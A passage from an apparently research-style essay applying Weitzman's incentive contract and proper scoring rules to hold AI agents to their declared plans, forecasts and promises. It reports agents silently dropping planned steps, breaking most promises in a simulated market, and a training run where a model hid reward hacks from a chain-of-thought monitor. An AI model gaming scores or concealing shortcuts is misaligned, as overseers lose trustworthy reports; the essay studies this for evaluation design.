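When the agent declares 6 pages and delivers 10, the quantile loss is 4/3, and 2 × 10 − 3 × 4/3 = 16, as before. So the contract is a flat rate for results minus a proper score for the forecast.

An agent scored only on its forecast could discard any pages above its target to make the forecast exact. The flat rate in Weitzman's contract removes this incentive because each extra page adds at least α to the payment, so discarding pages lowers the payment whenever α is above zero. Similarly, the reward for success stops an agent from failing on purpose under the Brier score.

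The scheme doesn't guarantee that the agent will try as hard as it can. Weitzman also considers a factory that can raise its output with extra effort. In the translation example, the evaluator might deduct 3 points for the computing time each extra page requires. The agent would do the extra work to avoid a shortfall, since each missing page loses it 4 points, but would stop at its target because another page earns only 1. Weitzman shows that the deduction for effort can then replace γ, the shortfall penalty, in the formula for the best target, which becomes the quantile (2 − 1)/(3 − 1), or one half. The agent declares the median of what it would deliver without extra effort, then does whatever extra work is needed to reach it.

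Weitzman gives a sensible rule for choosing the three rates. β should match the value of a unit the buyer expected, α the value of an unexpected unit, and γ the damage from an unexpected shortage. If a client books proofreaders according to the declared page count, an extra page may have to wait and a missing page leaves a proofreader idle. A client who doesn't plan around the declaration has little reason to use different rates and could just pay for the pages delivered.

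The method also works for costs, with the signs reversed. Weitzman suggests it for government projects where the contractor can predict the final bill better than the government can. At the same rates, an agent that declares how much it will spend would lose 2 points per declared dollar, get back 1 for each dollar left unspent, and lose 4 for each dollar of overrun. On a job that costs $10, the agent would lose 20 points if it declares $10, 24 if it declares $14, and 28 if it declares $6. If the agent is unsure of the cost, it should declare a budget that it has a two-in-three chance of staying within.

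### Sales bonuses and the ratchet effect

In 1978 Gonik described a similar scheme in business, in which IBM's Brazilian operation tied salespeople's bonuses to their own forecasts. The company set each salesperson an objective, the salesperson submitted a forecast, and the bonus depended on both figures and on actual sales. Someone with an objective of 100 who forecast 100 and sold 100 earned 120% of the standard bonus. With the same objective and sales, a forecast of either 50 or 150 earned 90%.

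In Weitzman's notation, the rates α, β and γ are in the proportion 1 to 2 to 3, so errors of the same size in either direction carry the same penalty, and the best forecast is the median. The Soviet rules required α to be at least 30% below β and γ to be at least 30% above it. A factory with both rates exactly 30% from β would also do best by declaring the median.

Both schemes encourage honest targets within a single period, but can fail to do so over several. Planners and sales managers tend to use last year's results to set this year's target, so good results make the next target harder, which is known as the ratchet effect. In Gonik's scheme, the bonus for an accurate forecast is 120% times sales divided by the objective. A salesperson with an objective of 100 who could sell 125 would earn 150% in the first year. If the company then raised the objective to 125, the same sales would earn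 only 120% from then on. Selling 100 every year would also earn 120%, with less work, so the extra effort raises the bonus only in the first year.

The Soviet reform tried to reduce the problem by fixing targets and rates for five years at a time. Weitzman thought this would help but not eliminate the problem, which he left out of his calculations because it made them too messy. He also had very little evidence of how the scheme was working in practice. Grigoriadis states in lecture slides on the model that the scheme failed because of the ratchet effect, but gives no data.

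### What carries over to AI models

Weitzman's contract carries over fairly well to AI models because it requires an agent that tends to choose whatever earns the most points, not one with feelings or possessions. A developer can encourage that tendency by training the model on the contract's scoring formula. The contract also requires a count that the agent can't inflate. A translation agent scored by the page could use wide margins, so the evaluator would have to count words and check the quality of the translation.

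Like any proper score, the contract can't give an agent knowledge it lacks. An agent that sincerely expects to deliver 14 pages but delivers 10 still earns only 12 points.

The ratchet effect should be easier to avoid with models than with factories. A factory manager holds back because she will still be there next year, when good results now would mean a higher target. If a developer rewards each job separately and starts each one in a fresh session, a model gains nothing on the next job by holding back on this one. The problem could return if an agent keeps a memory between jobs and its reward covers all of them together. In that case, the evaluator should set the rates and any starting target in advance and not adjust them to the agent's results.

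Schelling's reason for commitment applies to any agent that negotiates. A company could use software to enforce a $16,000 spending limit on its purchasing agent, so that the agent could not offer more. But the seller must be able to verify the limit. An agent that merely writes "I can't go above $16,000" is in the position of the buyer before he made his bet. The company must also be unable to raise the limit easily, or the seller will ask the agent to check with its manager.

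It is less clear that models have Strotz's weakness of will. Agents do drop their own plans, but some evidence suggests this is because they forget steps or continue a pattern they have fallen into. A fine agreed in advance won't help an agent that has forgotten the plan. To look for the reversal Strotz described, an evaluator could ask an agent at the start of a job whether it should run a slow test at step 40, then show it the plan again at step 40 and ask whether to go ahead. If the agent regularly said yes at the start and no at step 40, without citing anything new, a penalty would be worth trying.

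Hard commitment devices work regardless of why the agent deviates. Shin's models followed the procedure much more often once the tools for bypassing it were gone. The usual drawback is that the agent also loses the option when using it would have been right.

The biggest difference is personal stakes. The Filipino smokers risked their own money, but a model usually has none, like Schelling's contractor with no assets. A user who wants compensation for a broken promise needs someone else to guarantee it, such as the company that operates the model, which has money and can be sued.

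Letting a model choose its own penalty would also be risky. Models that don't know how they will behave later could make the same mistake as John's savers, and an overly agreeable model would accept almost any contract. The gym experiment suggests that, before treating a model's acceptance as informative, an evaluator could offer it a penalty for running fewer than ten tests and, in a separate session, a penalty for running more than ten. A model that accepts both is probably being agreeable.

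## The argument for binding models to what they declare

An evaluator can bind a model with a penalty, with software that carries out what the model declared, or with a public record of breaches. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People and programs rely on what models declare.
2. A declaration with no consequence need not be informative.
3. A consequence can make it more informative.
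4. It is fair to hold a model to a figure that it chose itself.

The conclusion that evaluators should bind models to their declarations doesn't quite follow from the four premises, even if all are true, because binding has drawbacks that the premises leave out.

### Whether anyone relies on a plan

For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who build software with coding agents. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or approved them without checking. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One barely reviewed an agent's finished code because the plan had already described it.

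However, some of the same people didn't expect the agent to stick to its plan. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, and others relied on tests. If users check the result anyway, it may not matter much whether the agent followed the plan.

Checks on the result can miss an agent's failure to follow its plan. In the main study, sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other with Waypoint, a planning tool the researchers had built. Agents then implemented all 32 plans unsupervised, and every implementation passed all the researchers' tests for the features. Yet one agent had stopped after the server-side work and left out the web and mobile changes in its plan. The tests didn't cover the interface, so a developer who relied on them would have thought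 the job was finished.

Programs rely on declarations too. The trading software in the study by Shen and colleagues, for example, gave more weight to plans that a model declared with more confidence. But there are many declarations that nobody relies on, such as the diary plans in Civilization VI. The premise that others rely on declarations gives an evaluator no reason to penalise an agent for dropping one of those plans.

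### What a declaration is worth without a consequence

Unenforced promises can be very unreliable. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined a simulated market in which agents emailed one another, sometimes promising to send money or products. The agents kept about 34% of the 525 promises that the researchers could check.

A recipient could apparently still have learned something from the rest of the email about whether to expect the promised money. Agents kept 57% of the promises in emails that the researchers had labelled as misaligned, but only 31.5% of those in neutral emails. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 83% and 29%. The misaligned emails contained only 58 promises, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

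Other unenforced declarations are much more reliable. The poker agents almost always made the move they had just stated, and Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence helps determine whether it abstains. An evaluator who assumes that every unenforced declaration is unreliable may add unnecessary penalties.

This is consistent with the premise, which is only that such declarations *need not* be informative. But it means an evaluator should measure how well a model's declarations match its results before deciding to bind the model to them.

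### Whether a consequence works

The simplest consequence is a penalty announced in the prompt, but models often fail to respond to it sensibly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with such prompts, including one that gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score under that rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 100/101, or about 99%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models of varying ability kept answering almost every question even when the penalties were so high that they should mostly have abstained.

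A model can also appear to respond to a penalty when something else in the prompt is changing its behavior. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models and stated the threshold t in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Viewed alone, the jump to 91% could be mistaken for an effect of the scoring rule.

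Poor self-knowledge wasn't the whole problem. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037.

These were small models, and the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose. Training can also succeed where a prompt fails, as it did when several groups trained models on the Brier score. But when Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold, the model didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen in training. A later version, trained on four thresholds instead of two, answered less often as the threshold rose but still failed the test Moon had set in advance.

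Felder and colleagues' study suggests that a record can also help. In Waypoint, the agent was asked to attach evidence, such as the output of a successful test, before marking a checkable requirement as complete. Agents carried out 31 of the 33 assessable commitments that developers had added to Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of the 18 added to ordinary plans.

It is unclear how much of that difference is due to the record, because Waypoint also changed how the plan looked and how developers reviewed it, and the two sets of commitments weren't the same. Six of the seven failures with ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or working in small increments, and Waypoint's instructions pushed agents towards testing. The developers, not the agents, had introduced these commitments, so the study is also better evidence about whether agents follow instructions than about whether they keep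 commitments of their own.

The premise that a consequence *can* help is therefore true but weak. An evaluator needs evidence that a particular consequence works on a particular model.

### Fairness when the prompt demanded the figure

It seems fair to penalise an agent for missing its own estimate of 15 to 30 minutes, since it could have declared 10 to 60. But models make many declarations only because the prompt requires them. Alpha Arena's models, for example, had to give a confidence score with every new position, even if they had no useful estimate.

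People pressed to make a decision may sound just as sure as people who volunteer one. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI agent pressed people to make decisions about their plans. On a five-point scale of certainty, the decisions the agent asked for averaged 4.31 and unprompted decisions averaged 4.35. Of people's answers to the agent's demands, 15.3% contained no decision, and some people said they didn't know, which a form with a compulsory field would not have allowed. These figures come from people and may not carry over to models, but they suggest that firm wording is poor evidence that someone wanted to commit.

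Using a proper score largely resolves the objection for probabilities. A model that has no idea whether it will succeed can honestly declare 50%, which gives a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever happens. It can also honestly declare a very wide range for its runtime, though neither answer scores well.

Requiring a plan is harder to defend, because an agent can't express "I don't know" as a list of steps. An agent that has to name eight steps before it has read the code can only guess at some of them. The evaluator can avoid this by accepting a partial plan, such as two steps to investigate the problem and a promise to declare the rest afterwards.

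### Different declarations, different exams

Results are also hard to compare when each model sets its own terms. Suppose one agent plans to "fix the bug and check it" and does both, while another lists twelve specific steps and carries out eleven. The agent with the vague plan gets the higher follow-through rate, although the other has given its user far more to rely on.

The data from Oota and colleagues contain a real example. On household chores in ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B kept to 50% of its plans with four or five steps, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 37%. Over all plans, however, DeepSeek came out ahead, by 27% to 22%. Gemma's plans averaged 7.6 steps and DeepSeek's 6.2, and both models did much worse on longer plans. (Gemma also did worse than DeepSeek on plans of six or seven steps, so length isn't the only reason for the reversal.)

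Forecasts are easier to compare because every model can forecast the same jobs and the evaluator can score every forecast with the same formula, using a logarithmic scale for durations.

When models choose which questions to answer, an evaluator can compare them at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. Moon used this method to check how well the models chose which answers to withhold. A simple rule withheld as many answers as each model did, choosing those the model had rated least likely to be true when asked separately. For every 100 abstentions, the models withheld about seven more correct answers than the rule did. The result is fragile, since a different self-assessment question reversed it, but comparing at equal coverage prevents a model from looking better just because it answered fewer questions.

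No such adjustment works well for plans. Even among plans of similar length, one may be short because the job is easy and another because it leaves out half the work. Follow-through rates are probably more useful for comparing an agent with its own earlier versions on the same jobs than for ranking different agents.

### Vague, timid and missing declarations

A penalty for missing a declaration can make a model improve its conduct or declare less. The second response is often easier.

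Vagueness is the easiest to prevent. Waypoint requires each phase of a plan to end with a yes-or-no criterion, and if software can check the criterion, the plan has to name the command and the expected result. But 49 of the 210 criteria in the study's Waypoint plans needed human judgement, for example about how a page looked. An evaluator who penalises only what software can check gives agents a reason to plan fewer checks that need human judgement.

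A model may declare less than it expects to achieve. Weitzman's contract deals with this for quantities by paying more for declared units than for undeclared ones. For promises, Tang and colleagues always report a model's failure rate alongside the rate at which it refused requests it could have carried out. A model that promises nothing then gets a perfect score for failures but a terrible one for refusals.

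In training, the same pressure can make a model stop answering altogether. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues in which models trained by reinforcement learning with an option to abstain could end up always abstaining. The remedy, as with the Brier score, is to reward useful work enough to make an honest attempt worthwhile.

### When a penalty makes a model less open

A more serious worry is that penalising what a model writes may teach it to hide what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

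Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that didn't contribute to any production model. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so a monitor that counted them would have reported a large improvement. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

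Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, so that there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop would then mostly reflect the model saying less about its hacks. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the change.

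Scoring a declared plan resembles this case in that the model can improve its score by changing the text instead of its conduct. An agent that keeps forgetting to run the full test suite can avoid the penalty by running it or by leaving it out of its plan. If it leaves the tests out, the user loses a warning that nobody will run them.

But Google's penalty applied to mentioning a shortcut, while a follow-through score penalises a mismatch between the plan and the log. An agent that openly plans to cheat and then cheats gets full marks, so it has no reason to hide the cheating unless the evaluator also deducts points for signs of cheating in the plan. That would recreate the problem in Google's run, and an evaluator can avoid it by looking for cheating in the log instead.

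The source of the plan also matters. A plan written for a user is a public statement, whereas written reasoning is closer to a scratchpad and is useful for monitoring because it is open. An evaluator who extracts plans from the reasoning and scores them puts direct pressure on that reasoning. Keeping the two apart may not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists, among the possible reasons why reasoning might become less revealing, that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded output. Training a model to write cautious plans might therefore make its reasoning more guarded too. Google's run can't settle this, because its penalty reached the reasoning directly. In Alpha Arena, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote something neutral in the visible field while it evaded the limit on holds, which is a small warning.

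Grading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), doesn't always do measurable damage. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported the company's own accidents and found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* praised OpenAI for publishing the analysis and for changing it in response to outside criticism. OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough grading pressure would do harm. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that a small amount of pressure could produce more capable and better-aligned agents. The effect seems to depend heavily on how strongly the developer applies that pressure in training.

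Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative about its behaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) did this by rewarding models for it. The improvement didn't come only from longer reasoning or from models copying their final answers into it, and a tentative analysis suggests that the reasoning became more consistent with the behaviour. This weakens the openness objection, because a developer could reward openness while binding a model to its plans. It would still be sensible to test for silent shortcuts before and after.

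### One run under five policies

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its online shop to a new payment provider. The agent lists eight steps and declares an 80% chance of success and a runtime of 15 to 30 minutes, with 80% confidence in that range.

The agent works for 36 minutes and fails. It completes five of the steps and amends two others before they fall due, because it discovers that the new provider has withdrawn a function they depended on. It tells the manager, and both changes pass the test for amendments. It never runs its planned check that refunds work, and doesn't mention this.

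The scores are:

Brier loss = (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

interval score = (30 − 15) + 10 × (36 − 30) = 75

strict follow-through = 5/8

follow-through with amendments honoured = (5 + 2)/8 = 7/8

Five policies treat this run quite differently:

| Policy | What the evaluator concludes |
|---|---|
| Ignore declarations | The agent failed. |
| Report consistency separately | The agent failed. A separate column lists five steps done, two amended and one dropped. |
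| Score forecasts only | The agent failed, with a Brier loss of 0.64 and an interval score of 75. The dropped check doesn't count. |
| Bind, with amendments allowed | The agent failed, has the same forecast losses, and loses points for one breach. |
| Enforce by execution | The refund check would have run, so the evaluator would be judging a different run. |

**Ignoring declarations** means that every model takes the same test and has no declaration to game. But an agent that had declared a 10% chance of success would get the same score as this one, even though its declaration would have warned its manager to arrange a backup. In Felder and colleagues' study, 16 implementations made without a plan also passed every test, so an evaluator using this policy would have concluded that the plans made no difference.

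Andrews and colleagues report consistency separately in CivBench, where follow-through has its own score. Reporting it this way gives the manager the most important fact about the plan, which is that nobody has tested refunds. Keeping the figure out of the agent's rank and reward also reduces the temptation to write vaguer plans, though a developer might still tune a model to improve a published number. The evaluator should report the three counts as well as the fraction, since 7/8 is the share of steps without a breach, not the share completed.

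**Scoring forecasts only** gives little evidence about an agent's calibration until there are many runs. A perfectly calibrated agent that declares 80% will fail one time in five, and its Brier loss will be 0.64 each time. Its runtime will also fall outside an 80% range one time in five, and both misses may well happen together, because a job that goes wrong tends to take longer. If the agent declared 80% on twenty independent jobs and succeeded on only ten, that would be strong evidence of overconfidence, because an agent with a true 80% chance of success would do that badly only about 0.3% of the time. A single run is enough to establish the dropped refund check, but this policy doesn't score it.

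**Binding with amendments allowed** penalises the agent for the refund check but not for the two changes it announced. Suppose success earns 10 points, each breach loses 1, and the two amendments raised the chance of success from 60% to 75%. The amendments then add 1.5 points to the agent's expected score. If the evaluator counted them as breaches, the agent would lose 2 points for making them, so it would score higher on average by keeping to its original steps, even though they were less likely to succeed.

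The main difficulty is labelling breaches correctly. If an evaluator wrongly marks each completed step as dropped 10% of the time, an agent that completes all eight steps has a 57% chance of at least one undeserved penalty. This is a realistic concern, because the two people who labelled ALFWorld runs for Oota and colleagues agreed only weakly. It would be safer to penalise only breaches that evaluators can prove from a log, such as a test that never ran.

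Keeping the necessary records also takes time and money. With Waypoint, developers and agents spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising a plan, compared with 8.2 in the ordinary planning mode. The agents then took 21.7 minutes to implement it instead of 15.0, at a cost of $4.15 instead of $3.29. These differences are for the whole Waypoint process, which also produced more tests. The extra time and money may be worth spending on a payment system but not on a small bug fix, and one developer in the study said he would choose between the two modes in much this way.

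**Enforcing by execution** would have made the refund check run, and it might have revealed the fault in time to fix it. Enforcement can help a weak agent. When software executed the planning method that Gemma had declared, Gemma's success rate rose from 15% to 56% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 26% on software bugs. But enforcing a bad plan is harmful, and bad plans can be hard to recognise in advance. On ALFWorld, a model's ratings of plan quality correlated with success at 0.18 at most. The software would also have needed a way to accept amendments, or it would have forced this agent to call a function that no longer existed.

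If the software enforced the declared runtime by stopping the agent at 30 minutes, the run would end inside the declared range and the interval score would improve from 75 to 15, even though the agent would be no better at forecasting. The manager would get a reliable time limit, which may be useful, but the evaluator should record that the software stopped the run and exclude that run from the runtime scores.

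An evaluator can apply different policies to different parts of the declaration. Here it could score the 80% and the time range as forecasts, have software run the refund check, and let the agent amend the other seven steps. If the manager also needs the job to stop after 30 minutes, the manager should set that limit separately, so that the agent's estimate remains a forecast that can be wrong.
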